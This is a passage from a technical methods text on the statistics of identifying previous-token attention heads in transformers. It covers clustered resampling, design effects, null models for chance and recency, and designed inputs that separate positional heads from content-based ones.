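A large sample can make a trivial departure from the threshold statistically significant, as with the earlier 6% head. Suppose a head gives the previous token an average of 3% of its attention in 128-token texts, where the threshold is 2.34%, and this share varies between texts with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Then $z$ is 2.1 with 10 texts and 21 with 1,000. With 1,000 texts, the p-value is practically zero, as it would be for a head that gives the previous token 60% of its attention.

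Standardised effect sizes don't reliably help here. Cohen's $d$, for example, divides the difference by the standard deviation. For the 3% head, the difference is 0.66 percentage points and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point, so $d$ is 0.66, which conventional guidelines place between a medium and a large effect. The value is high because the head's weight varies little across texts, even though the head sends 97% of its attention elsewhere. The raw weight, with an interval around it, is much easier to interpret.

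Consistency on its own is also poor evidence of a fixed offset. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, scored heads by how much their attention patterns varied across sample texts, to find heads whose patterns they could freeze during training. The low-variance heads tended to have diffuse attention. They gave 19.0% of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 40.7% for other heads matched by layer. Part of the reason is that squared changes are smaller when attention is spread over more tokens. If a head moves all its weight from one token to another, the squared changes add up to 2. If it moves its weight from 100 tokens to 100 different ones, spread evenly each time, they add up to 0.02. A diffuse head can therefore appear stable even when it attends to completely different tokens.

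### Why positions in one text are not independent

A hundred texts of 128 tokens contain 12,700 positions with a previous token, but these are not 12,700 independent measurements, because positions in one text share a subject, a style and often a format. If a head gives less attention to the previous token in computer code, a single program contributes 127 low weights for the same reason. Treating repeated measurements as separate evidence is called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives Hurlbert's account of the error and recommends using the item, not the repeated measurement, as the unit of analysis.

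The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation $\rho$, which is the share of the total variance that lies between texts. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, applies a correction to grouped text data that Kish developed for surveys. Suppose each text contributes $B$ weights with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two weights from the same text have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum contains $B$ variances and $B(B-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of their mean is

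$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}\,\bigl[1 + \rho(B-1)\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which would be 1 if the weights were independent. With $B = 127$ and $\rho = 0.1$, it is $1 + 0.1 \times 126 = 13.6$, and the effective sample size is $12{,}700 / 13.6$, or about 934. Standard errors are $\sqrt{13.6} \approx 3.7$ times as large as they would be for 12,700 independent weights.

Longer texts do little to help:

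| Texts | Positions per text | Total positions | Effective observations at $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 127 | 12,700 | 934 |
| 100 | 1,023 | 102,300 | 991 |
| 1,000 | 127 | 127,000 | 9,338 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

At this correlation, 100 texts of any length provide at most 1,000 effective observations. The last row corresponds to Xu's last-position measurements. These use far fewer weights than the first row but provide about twice as much information, although only about that position.

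The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the right value will differ between heads and corpora. Anglin uses about 0.1 in simulations as a moderate case. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) studies a different measure, whether a name-tagging model's scores fall below a cut-off, and estimates correlations of 0.063 and 0.050 between sentences in the same document. Drawing whole documents until they supplied about 1,000 sentences gave an effective sample between 1.6 and 3.1 times smaller than drawing sentences separately, depending on the cut-off. At a correlation of 0.05, the 12,700 positions in the example would give an effective sample of about 1,740.

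The loss of precision can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) computed standard errors for language-model test scores with and without a correction for questions that share a source. The correction roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a test with several reading-comprehension questions per passage, but increased it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Pande and colleagues avoid this error because each sequence contributes one score and their sample size is the number of sequences. If several sequences come from the same document, though, it is safer to treat each document as the unit.

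### An interval for the previous-token score

The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole texts, gives a lower bound on the head's mean weight without an assumed value of $\rho$. For 100 texts, the procedure is:

1. Draw 100 texts at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others are absent. Keep every position of each text drawn.
2. Compute the mean weight on the previous token, $M_1$, from this sample, along with $M_1 - M_0$ and $M_1 - M_2$, its differences from the mean weights at offsets 0 and 2.
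3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 5th percentile of each quantity as a one-sided 95% lower bound.

The attention patterns are already in memory, so none of this requires another run of the model. For texts of equal length, the ordinary standard error of the per-text means is nearly the same. Suppose $M_1$ is 0.60 and individual weights have a standard deviation of 0.3. With $\rho = 0.1$, the standard error is about 0.0098 and the lower bound is about 0.58. The researcher can then claim that the head gives the previous token at least 58% of its attention on average in texts of this kind. That meets a threshold of 50% but not one of 80%.

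The two differences deal with the weakness of the local sieve. If a head divides its attention between the current and previous tokens, $M_1$ can be well above zero while $M_1 - M_0$ is close to zero. The data support offset 1 over its neighbours only if both lower bounds are above zero. In a model without a causal mask, the comparison should also include the next token.

These comparisons need to use the same texts for both offsets. Miller gives the standard error of such a paired difference as

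$$SE_{1-0} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_0^2 - 2r\,SE_1 SE_0}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two scores across texts. When two language models answer the same questions, $r$ is usually positive and pairing narrows the interval. For two offsets in one head, it may well be negative, because attention to one token leaves less for the other. Let $M_1 = 0.350$ and $M_0 = 0.325$, each with a standard error of 0.01 over 100 texts. Treating them as unrelated gives a lower bound of 0.0015 on the difference, just above zero. If $r$ is −0.5, the correct bound is −0.0037, and the data don't establish that the head prefers the previous token. Resampling whole texts takes this correlation into account automatically.

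Intervals become unreliable when there are few texts, even with the right unit. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, a nominal 5% test has a false-positive rate of 8% to 12%. Anglin simulated about 30 yes-or-no outcomes per person with a true rate of 0.9, a setup similar to measuring the share of positions at which the previous token gets the largest weight. With fewer than 20 people, the cluster bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time. For clustered yes-or-no data, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that represents the differences between groups directly.

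The bootstrap can also understate the uncertainty in a nearly perfect head's score. If the previous token gets the largest weight at every position in all 100 texts, every resample also scores 100%, and the bootstrap interval has no width. Anglin fixes this by adding one artificial group, with one success and one failure, before resampling, so that the interval has some width.

### Intervals for heads in recent research

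Some recent work on attention heads resamples whole texts or trials. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) gives each head's score a 95% interval from 1,000 resamples of the trials that passed its filter. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026), each of 100,000 iterations redraws 48 sentences and the set of four comparison heads. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language-model evaluations, includes a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

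None of these intervals is for a previous-token score. The nearest measurement is in *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025), which studied heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, as from "lamb" to "marinated". Because the two words are adjacent, a previous-token head would look like one of these heads. To tell them apart, Rivière and Trott measured each head's average attention to the previous token throughout a sentence and subtracted it. This compares scores within texts, but it uses the previous-token score as a baseline for a claim about word meaning. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) ranks previous-token heads using plain averages over 128 random sequences, though the 128 separate scores would be enough to compute an interval.

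The interval may be narrow for a strong previous-token head. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured each head's share of a model's total attention, after scaling the attention weights by the size of what the head writes. The ranking of heads on one document had an average correlation of 0.95 with their ranking over the model's other documents. But this measure sums attention over all source positions, so a head could change its offset and keep the same share.

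Measurements of how heads affect the model's output look much less stable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled their data 100 times and each time reran the search for important connections between components. The resulting circuits differed considerably, and the effect of a single connection varied widely from input to input. They recommend routine bootstrap resampling and note that researchers seldom report the uncertainty of such results. These findings concern interventions, so they don't imply that previous-token scores are equally unstable.

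An interval can also be too high because of how the researcher chose the head. The highest score out of 144 is likely to be high partly by luck, and resampling the same texts for that head alone doesn't correct for that. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes its intervals as conditional on the selected heads because it doesn't repeat the selection within the bootstrap. Choosing the head on one set of texts and computing its interval on another avoids the problem without a correction for the number of heads.

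A head can be mislabeled even when its score is measured precisely. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) looked for heads in GPT-2 small that detect whether a token has occurred before, using 10,000 bootstrap resamples and a correction for testing all 144 heads. Layer 3, head 0 was one of four candidates and was highly selective for repeated tokens, but further controls showed that it attends strongly to all earlier content, whether or not it repeats.

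## Baselines for what chance would produce

An interval shows how precisely a researcher has measured a head's score. Whether the score is high depends on what a head without the claimed function would get, and a null model supplies that figure. The even-spread null compares every head with one that has no preferences at all, which almost any trained head can beat. Other null models hold more of the real situation fixed, so rejecting them rules out more explanations:

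| Null model | What it holds fixed | What rejecting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random attention | The number of visible tokens | The weights on the previous token are not arbitrary |
| Random target | The head's real attention patterns | The previous token gets more than most positions do |
| Randomised network | The architecture and the texts | Training produced the high score |
| Matched comparison | The head, the text and some feature of the target | That feature alone doesn't explain the score |
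| Recency decay | The head's attention to the other offsets | Offset 1 stands out from a general preference for recent tokens |

The hardest case for these baselines is a head that merely favours recent tokens. Suppose such a decay head gives each token about 0.61 times the weight of the token after it. In a long text, it gives 39% of its attention to the current token, 24% to the previous one, 14% to the one before that, and so on. Its output is a blend of the last few tokens, so it is not a previous-token head.

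### Random attention weights

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different context sizes (the number of tokens a model can process at once). With contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens, the induction scores were fairly high but hardly rose during training. When only four tokens are available, random attention gives each a quarter of the weight on average. To estimate the scores expected by chance, Aoyama et al. drew attention weights from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which every set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 is equally likely. To count as above random at the 1% level, a score had to reach 0.72, 0.35 or 0.16 for the three context sizes, respectively.

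The same method works for offsets because the distribution treats all visible positions alike. The induction score is already a kind of offset score, because the test text is a random sequence of $L$ tokens followed by an exact copy, which puts the target $L-1$ places back for every token in the copy. With a context of 4, $L$ is 2 and the target is the previous token. The threshold of 0.72 is therefore also a threshold for previous-token attention, and a perfect previous-token head would get a perfect induction score on that test.

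The threshold for a single weight has a simple formula. Drawing $n$ weights from the uniform Dirichlet distribution is equivalent to breaking a stick of length 1 at $n-1$ random points and taking the lengths of the pieces. The first piece is longer than $t$ only if all $n-1$ breaks fall beyond $t$, and every piece has the same distribution as the first, so

$$P(a > t) = (1-t)^{n-1}$$

Setting this probability to 0.01 gives

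$$t = 1 - 0.01^{1/(n-1)}$$

These thresholds are well above the published ones, probably because Aoyama and colleagues average the induction score over all 2, 4 or 8 tokens in the copy instead of using a single weight. Several independent weights are rarely all high by chance. For a context of 4, the score averages one weight from a row with three visible tokens and one from a row with four. The probability that this average exceeds $t$ is $(2-2t)^5/10$ for $t$ above one half, which gives a threshold of 0.68.

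| Context | Single weight | Average over the copy | Published threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.785 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.482 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.264 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Averaging accounts for nearly all of the gap. The small remaining difference at context 4 may come from details of their simulation.

The threshold also depends on how many texts are averaged. A threshold of 0.72 is right for one pass over one sequence, but averaging a head's score over 100 sequences lowers the threshold for a context of 4 to about 0.33, because the average under the null model settles near 0.29. A score of 0.5 would therefore be unremarkable for one sequence but far above chance as an average over 100. The 1% threshold for the mean weight on the previous token, $M_1$, also drops, from about 4.6% for one text of 128 tokens to about 3.6% for 100 such texts, just above the null average of 3.5%. The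 decay head's mean weight of 24% on the previous token is well above both thresholds.

The uniform Dirichlet distribution is also a poor description of an untrained head. Softmax produces this distribution when each score is independently the logarithm of an exponential random variable, which gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.28. GPT-2's usual initialisation gives scores with a standard deviation of about 0.31, so its attention starts out much more even. With 128 visible tokens, the 99th percentile of a single attention weight is about 0.015 in an untrained GPT-2, compared with 0.036 under the Dirichlet null. Trained heads can be far more uneven than either. A test against "random attention" therefore assumes a particular degree of unevenness, and rejecting the null may only mean that this assumption is wrong for the head being tested.

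### Random target positions

A second approach keeps the head's real attention patterns and makes the target random. Xu used a selectivity score, which divides attention to a target by an average position's share. For each model, Xu computed this score 500 times, each time with a random non-special position instead of the induction target, and used the 99th percentile as a noise floor. This approach doesn't require assuming how uneven attention is, because it uses the model's own attention weights.

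The floor turned out to be low. In all five models that Xu tested this way, it lay below a selectivity of 2, which on a 256-token sequence is less than 1% of a head's attention. The number of heads above it was correspondingly large:

| Model | Heads above the noise floor | Heads in the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 18.1% | not screened at this threshold |
| Pythia 410M | 18.5% | 11 of 384 |
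| Pythia 1B | 25.8% | 3 of 128 |
| OLMo 1B | 4.7% | 3 of 256 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 27.3% | 4 of 256 |

In Pythia 1B, about 33 heads exceed the floor, but only three have an induction selectivity of at least 50, and removing those three cuts the model's accuracy on the induction test by 94%. Xu therefore recommends a selectivity of 2 only as a first filter. This filter kept every head with a selectivity of 10 or more and left 21% to 38% of heads for further analysis.

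Xu compared the attention a head gives to induction targets with the attention it gives to random earlier positions. This comparison is weaker for the previous token, because most random positions are far away. In a 256-token text, a random earlier position has only a 2% chance of being within five tokens of the last token. A head that favours recent tokens therefore gives the previous token much more attention than a typical random position, even if it doesn't read from a fixed offset.

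A 99th-percentile threshold doesn't exclude the decay head. Only two or three of the 256 weights in a row exceed that row's 99th percentile. In the decay head's last row, the current token has the largest weight and the previous token the second largest, so the previous token passes. It would pass even if the decay were so gradual that its weight was only slightly larger than that of the token before it. When the target is the previous token, this null model mostly tests whether the head's attention favours nearby positions.

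### Randomised networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had deliberately skipped the correction for the number of regions tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, since several of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes running the complete analysis on such networks and requiring the trained network to do better than they do.

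The test has four steps:

1. Choose a statistic $T$ for how well the explanation fits, and compute $T_{\text{obs}}$ for the trained network.
2. Create $B$ networks with the same architecture and newly randomised weights.
3. Run the same analysis on each, which gives $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Compute the p-value as

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network as one of the possible draws, which keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number $B$ of random networks. It also means the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(B+1)$, which is about 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100.

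The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's internal vectors. On 1,000 film reviews, probes predicted sentiment from every layer of BERT much better than guessing. But no layer did significantly better than 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. A random network can do this well because it still gives different words different vectors, and the words in a review are strong evidence of its sentiment. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may well contain information about parts of speech, but the test gives no evidence that training put it there.

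In a third experiment, the researchers kept the word embeddings of Pythia 160M and randomised everything after them. Probes that predicted the location of a named place explained about 45% of the variance from the embeddings alone, and still explained 38% after the last random layer. Probes on the trained model's final layers did significantly better. The null model shared the trained model's embeddings, so the comparison isolated what the later layers added.

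For an offset score, the statistic would be $M_1$. The test is easier to pass here than for probes, because random weights preserve information about words but usually don't create a preference for the previous token. In an untrained GPT-2, a head gives the previous token roughly the even share of its attention, so a trained head that gives it only 6% would probably score higher than all 100 random networks. The decay head would pass too, unless the architecture favours recent tokens.

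Researchers can also reinitialise only the layer that contains the head, which keeps the head's input realistic and measures what that layer's weights contribute. Another baseline is an early training checkpoint, which shows whether the behaviour developed later, but the checkpoint has to be early enough. In three 1B-class models, Xu found that both previous-token and induction circuits formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. A checkpoint from 5% of the way through would already contain previous-token heads, so a real previous-token head in the final model might not score higher than this baseline. Suitable checkpoints don't always exist. Aoyama and colleagues point out that the earliest OLMo checkpoint had already been trained on 4 billion tokens, by which time induction heads had probably formed.

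### What untrained models already show

Whether a randomised network favours recent tokens depends mainly on its positional encoding. With learned absolute encodings, each position starts with its own random vector. Some pairs of positions get higher scores than others, but the scores don't depend systematically on distance, so the average attention weight along a diagonal stays close to what uniform attention would give.

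ALiBi is different because its distance penalty applies before any training. With eight heads, the standard penalties per token are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. If the content scores are near zero, a head with penalty $m$ gives the token at offset $\delta$ a weight proportional to $e^{-m\delta}$. For $m = 1/2$, each step back multiplies the weight by $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61, so this untrained head is the decay head. On a 256-token sequence, its previous-token selectivity is 61 by Xu's printed formula, which passes the screen at 50. The head with the smallest penalty gives the previous token only 0.6% of its attention. A fair test of a trained ALiBi head would therefore compare it with untrained heads that have the same penalty.

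RoPE has no built-in penalty, but an untrained RoPE model may still favour some offsets. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained models that used RoPE. With one random seed, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-2 variant predicted the same token for 10.2% of 1,024-token sequences, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. With another seed, it favoured a different token. They traced this to the model's internal vectors, which contract towards a common direction set by the random weights. In a small LLaMA-2 model, the most frequently predicted token accounted for less than 0.1% of predictions.

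This finding about predictions and internal vectors also has a consequence for attention. RoPE's score for two tokens at distance $\delta$ is $q^T R_\delta k$, where $R_\delta$ is a rotation that depends only on the distance. In the first layer, the tokens' vectors are still unrelated, so the scores average out to about zero at every distance. In later layers, if all vectors point in nearly the same direction, all queries are nearly equal and so are all keys. The score then depends almost entirely on $\delta$, so the head attends slightly more to certain offsets, which stay the same from text to text.

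The preference should be small. With GPT-2's usual initialisation, a score one standard deviation above average raises an attention weight by about a third, which might increase the previous token's share of attention from 3.5% to between 4% and 5% in a 128-token text. With 100 texts, that increase is enough to reject the random-attention null. So if the contraction is strong enough, some untrained heads would pass that test, though none would give close to half their attention to the previous token. Measuring attention by offset in untrained RoPE models would show how large the effect is.

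The cause of attention sinks may already be present in untrained models. At the first position a head averages only one vector, while at later positions it averages many, which cancels out much of their variation. Li, Tong and colleagues argue that this difference leads to sinks in trained models. If so, part of the attention to the first token is structural.

### Matched comparisons

A matched comparison tests the target against alternatives that share some feature with it. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, used one to study how closely a head's output at a position aligns with the head's value vector for that position. They measured alignment by cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Their baseline was the cosine with the value vector of a randomly chosen earlier token in the same text. Across nine models with 5,408 heads in total, the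 baseline accounted for 48% to 63% of the alignment, so usually half or more of what looked specific to a token's own value was common to other values in the text.

Subtracting the baseline also changed the apparent effect of model size. The raw cosine fell from 0.483 in GPT-2 to 0.340 in Pythia 6.9B, but the part above the baseline stayed between 0.14 and 0.21 with no steady trend. Previous-token scores could mislead in the same way. If larger models spread their attention more evenly over recent tokens, $M_1$ would fall even if its lead over the scores at neighbouring offsets did not.

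Their check for attention sinks is closer to the baseline needed for an offset claim. It compares attention to the first token with the average for the next three, using only reading positions from the ninth token onward. In GPT-2, the first token receives 0.403 and the next three average 0.003. Those three tokens are also early in the text and far from most reading positions, so being early can't explain the difference.

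The corresponding check for a previous-token head compares offset 1 with other nearby offsets. Xu already measures the average attention to offsets 2 to 5, but uses it to define a separate class of "local" heads. This average also works well as a baseline for separating the examples. Head A, which gives 60% of its attention to the previous token and spreads the rest evenly, gives offset 1 about 380 times the local average. The decay head gives offset 1 only 3 times the local average, compared with 61 times the even share. A ratio of 3 is still above 1, so a test whose null hypothesis is equal attention to all nearby offsets would reject that hypothesis for the decay head as well.

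An intervention can also be compared with a matched control. Basavaraj and Kumar trained small models that could remove the part of each head's output aligned with its own value, and others that could remove a fixed arbitrary direction. Over eight random seeds, the first change lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats ($p = 0.002$) and the second made no detectable difference ($p = 0.20$), so the benefit depended on which direction the model could remove.

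A single matched control isn't always enough. When Xu removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers as the induction heads in Pythia 1B, one random choice raised accuracy on the induction test from 4% to 36%. Eight further choices averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. In OLMo 1B, eight such choices ranged only from 0.75% to 1.95%. The variation was hard to predict, so it is safer to draw several controls and report their range.

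### A null model for recency

A head whose attention decays with distance attends to the previous token more than any baseline that assumes equal attention to the alternatives predicts. Distinguishing it from a head that reads from a fixed offset requires a null model in which attention falls with distance. One can fit a smooth decay curve to attention at the other offsets, use it to predict attention to the previous token, and check whether the observed attention is higher.

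The quickest version uses the two neighbouring offsets. If every step back multiplies the weight by the same factor, $M_1$ is the geometric mean of its neighbours:

$$\widehat{M}_1 = \sqrt{M_0 M_2}$$

The excess factor, $M_1 / \widehat{M}_1$, is 1 for the decay head. It can't exceed 1 for a head whose rate of decay varies between texts. If such a head mixes decays with factors $r_m$ and shares $w_m$, then $M_0 = \sum w_m$, $M_1 = \sum w_m r_m$ and $M_2 = \sum w_m r_m^2$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $M_1^2 \le M_0 M_2$. A bell-shaped decay can raise the factor above 1, but only to 1.13 if its standard deviation is two tokens.

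This version fails for heads that avoid the current token. If attention is near zero at offset 0 and then decays smoothly from offset 1, the geometric mean is far too low. Extending the decay back from offsets 2 and 3 solves this problem:

$$\widehat{M}_1 = \frac{M_2^2}{M_3}$$

The two predictions give different results for these four invented heads:

| Head | Attention at offsets 0, 1, 2, 3 | Excess over offsets 0 and 2 | Excess over offsets 2 and 3 |
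|---|---|---|---|
| Decay head | 0.39, 0.24, 0.14, 0.09 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Same decay, avoiding the current token | 0.01, 0.39, 0.24, 0.14 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Blurred previous-token head | 0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.03 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Head A | 0.0016, 0.60, 0.0016, 0.0016 | 380 | 380 |

The second head shows why both columns matter. It gives its largest weight to the previous token at every position, so it scores 100% on the largest-weight measure, but 60% of its attention goes to tokens further back. Only the last column shows that the weight at offset 1 follows the same decay as the weights at larger offsets.

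The blurred head's excess factor of 1.8 looks low for a head that gives the previous token 60% of its attention. It is low because the head's attention falls steeply from 0.10 to 0.03, and extending that decay backwards predicts 0.33 at offset 1. A very steep decay that starts at the previous token is hard to distinguish from a previous-token head, and in the extreme case they are identical, so the null model needs a limit on steepness. If the weight can fall by at most half with each step back, the prediction for the blurred head is about 0.20 and its excess factor is 3. With this limit, no decay in the null model can give the previous token more than half of a head's attention.

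With real data, using more than two offsets makes the prediction less sensitive to noise:

1. Use only reading positions from the twelfth token onward. Offsets 0 to 10 then all exist, and none of them lands on the first token, where a sink would distort the averages.
2. Compute the mean weight at each of these offsets.
3. Leave out offset 1 and fit the curve $c + a r^\delta$ to offsets 2 to 10, with $a$ and $c$ at least 0 and $r$ between 0.5 and 1. The constant $c$ absorbs attention that the head spreads evenly.
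4. Divide $M_1$ by the curve's value at offset 1.
5. Resample whole texts, repeat the fit each time, and take a lower bound on the excess factor.

The fit leaves out offset 0 because many heads treat the current token differently from earlier ones. The form of the curve is a choice, so the analysis is worth repeating with another form, such as a power of the distance. A slightly wrong curve could produce a lower bound just above 1 but could not plausibly produce one of 10, since another smooth curve that fits offsets 2 to 10 equally well is unlikely to predict ten times as much at offset 1. The same procedure can test offset 2 or 3 if the fit leaves out that offset instead.

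Even a large excess factor doesn't establish that position alone determines where the head reads. Neighbouring tokens are often grammatically related, so a head that attends to grammatically related tokens would probably show a spike at offset 1 on ordinary text. The test could then reject all five null models even though the head doesn't follow a positional rule.

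## Designed inputs that expose false identification

Grammar is only one reason a content-based head may attend to the previous token. That token may also be the first half of a split word, or the word a task depends on. Researchers can distinguish these content-based rules from a fixed-offset rule by using texts in which the rules select different tokens.

Most of these tests move the relevant word and measure where the attention goes. For three invented heads, the results might be:

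| Head | Attention to previous token when it is the relevant word | Attention to previous token when the relevant word is four back | Attention to the relevant word four back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Content-based | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Mixed | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the relevant word is always adjacent, the data contain only the first column of figures, which is the same for every head. Adding more texts of that kind will not help tell the heads apart.

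### Grammatical links between neighbours

In Pande and colleagues' tests of BERT, 42.1% to 88.8% of syntactic heads also qualified as local, depending on the task, with an average of 70.9%. Syntactic and local scores had rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. Heads that link verbs and their objects often overlapped with heads that attend to preceding tokens, which fits English word order, since the object usually follows its verb.

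Pande and colleagues attribute the overlap to related words being close together, so a head that attends to nearby tokens will also attend to related ones. But heads that follow grammar and find most of their targets nearby could produce the same figures. The local sieve also extends two tokens in each direction, so the share of syntactic heads that resemble previous-token heads is probably lower than 70.9%.

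Sentences with words between the subject and verb can distinguish a previous-token head from a head that links verbs to their subjects. In "The dog barked", both heads attend from "barked" to "dog". In "The dog near the trees barked", the previous-token head attends from "barked" to "trees", while the subject-linking head still attends to "dog", four tokens back.

A corpus with grammatical labels allows the same comparison without writing new sentences. Suppose a head always gives 0.8 of its attention to a related word, and that word is the previous token at 42% of positions, the rate of adjacent relations in Vig and Belinkov's corpus. The head's mean weight on the previous token is then at least about 0.34, enough to make it look like a moderate previous-token head. But at positions where the related word is three or more tokens away, its weight on the previous token can't exceed 0.2.

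Researchers usually check whether position could explain a head that appears to track grammar. Voita and colleagues accepted a head as syntactic only if it beat a position-based classifier by at least 10%, and Clark and colleagues also compared heads with positional baselines. The best single BERT head found 34.5% of all grammatical links, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that always attaches words in the same direction. Testing whether a head reads from a fixed offset requires the reverse check, ruling out that the head is following grammatical links instead.

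Even if a head still attends to the subject when the subject moves to offset 4, the model may not rely on that head for grammar. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* reports that intervening on such heads affected grammatical predictions more than intervening on random heads, but on only one of two measures.

### Pieces of one word

Ferrando and colleagues describe subword-joiner heads, which attend only to earlier tokens of the word they are processing. In a two-token word, the only earlier token is the previous one, so a subword-joiner head can look like a previous-token head. Longer words distinguish the two. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) examines four-token words in Pythia 2.8B and finds that layer 2, head 5 moves information from the earlier tokens to the last. The last token attends most strongly to the first, three tokens back, whereas a previous-token head would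 attend to the third.

Pairs of whole words also distinguish a previous-token head from a subword joiner. In "the cat", a previous-token head attends from "cat" to "the", just as it attends from the second half of a split word to the first. A subword joiner has no earlier piece of "cat" to attend to, so its attention goes elsewhere, probably to a sink.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used this contrast to measure what attention contributes. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally processes as single tokens and split them artificially, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", and "error" into "err" and "or". The model reconstructed "poor" well and "error" badly. The researchers then copied the output of the second attention layer at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and measured how far the model's late representation moved towards that of "poor".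 This closed 50.8% of the gap across many such pairs, compared with 6.2% for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

The experiment measures the effect of the information the heads carry, so it doesn't establish that they ignore the previous token in "the cat". A previous-token head could deliver "the" and "po" equally reliably, while later components make much more use of "po". For the split words, the effect came almost entirely from the value vectors, and exchanging attention patterns between runs made little difference. Comparing the heads' attention patterns on split words and on ordinary pairs like "the cat" would show whether the heads are subword joiners.

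Information can also travel the length of a word without any head reading from far back. Busigin and Pinter found that in longer words, the middle pieces relay information from the first piece to the last. In five-token words, each middle piece contributed about one layer later than the piece before it, as expected if the information moves in short steps. Finding the first piece's information at the last piece is therefore not evidence that a head reads from a long offset.

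Converting attention from tokens to words can hide a fixed token offset. Clark and colleagues sum the attention to a word's tokens and average the attention from them. For a three-token word, a perfect previous-token head then gives one third of its attention to the previous word and two thirds to the word itself, because the second and third tokens attend within the word. Offset claims should therefore be based on token-level patterns, or state that the offset is measured in words.

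### A preference for recent tokens

Long sequences of random tokens without repeats can separate a previous-token head from one that favours recent tokens. Moving the relevant word can't, because both heads attend by position. In random sequences, content gives no offset a consistent advantage, so comparing the average attention over many of them with the recency-decay null can show whether attention spikes at offset 1 or declines gradually with distance.

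*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of attention to the previous token in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, using both random tokens and text from the dataset. Layer 1, head 1 was the clearest previous-token head on both. Many other heads also gave the previous token a substantial share of their attention, and the researchers traced much of the behaviour in layer 1 to a mechanism shared by several heads that favours small offsets generally. They describe this behaviour as both "previous token" and "recent token". Choosing between the two descriptions requires measuring attention at offsets 2 to 10, particularly for the weaker heads.

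### Templates with a constant distance

Studies of a single task often generate their prompts from a template. In "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Peru is", the country comes immediately before "is". A head that attends to countries and a head that attends to the previous token therefore have the same attention at the final position, however many countries the researcher tries. Adding words between the country and "is", as in "The capital of France, as most people know, is", lets the researcher tell the two heads apart. The number of added words needs to vary, since a constant number would only replace one fixed offset with another.

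A reproducible label can still be wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labels heads by their average attention from the position where the model makes its prediction. It uses the study's own task inputs because head roles depend on the input distribution. The labels agreed across draws of those inputs for 77% to 87% of heads, which limits how much of the labelling could be sampling noise. But if a task keeps a word at a constant distance from the prediction position, every draw will produce the same wrong label.

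Other roles found on a single task have the same limitation. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a head in a Qwen model that was necessary mainly at the answer positions of maths problems. Further controls showed that the damage from intervening on it was not specific to arithmetic. The paper treats such roles as local descriptions until they are confirmed on more tasks, and the same caution applies to a previous-token label based on one template.

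### Repeated text

When tokens repeat, different kinds of head can attend to the same position. In the sequence A B A, B is both the token before the second A and the token after the first, so a previous-token head and an induction head at the second A both attend to it. In "very very", a previous-token head at the second "very" attends to the first, and so does a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier occurrences of the current token.

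The standard induction test can't distinguish an induction head from a head that reads from a fixed offset, usually a large one, because the induction target is always the same distance back. Varying the length of the repeated block separates them, because only the induction head's offset changes with the length.

The first copy of the block is enough to test a previous-token claim if its tokens are all different. Induction and duplicate-token heads then have no earlier occurrence of the current token to match, while a previous-token head still attends to the previous token.

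### Fixed-offset heads hidden by a sink

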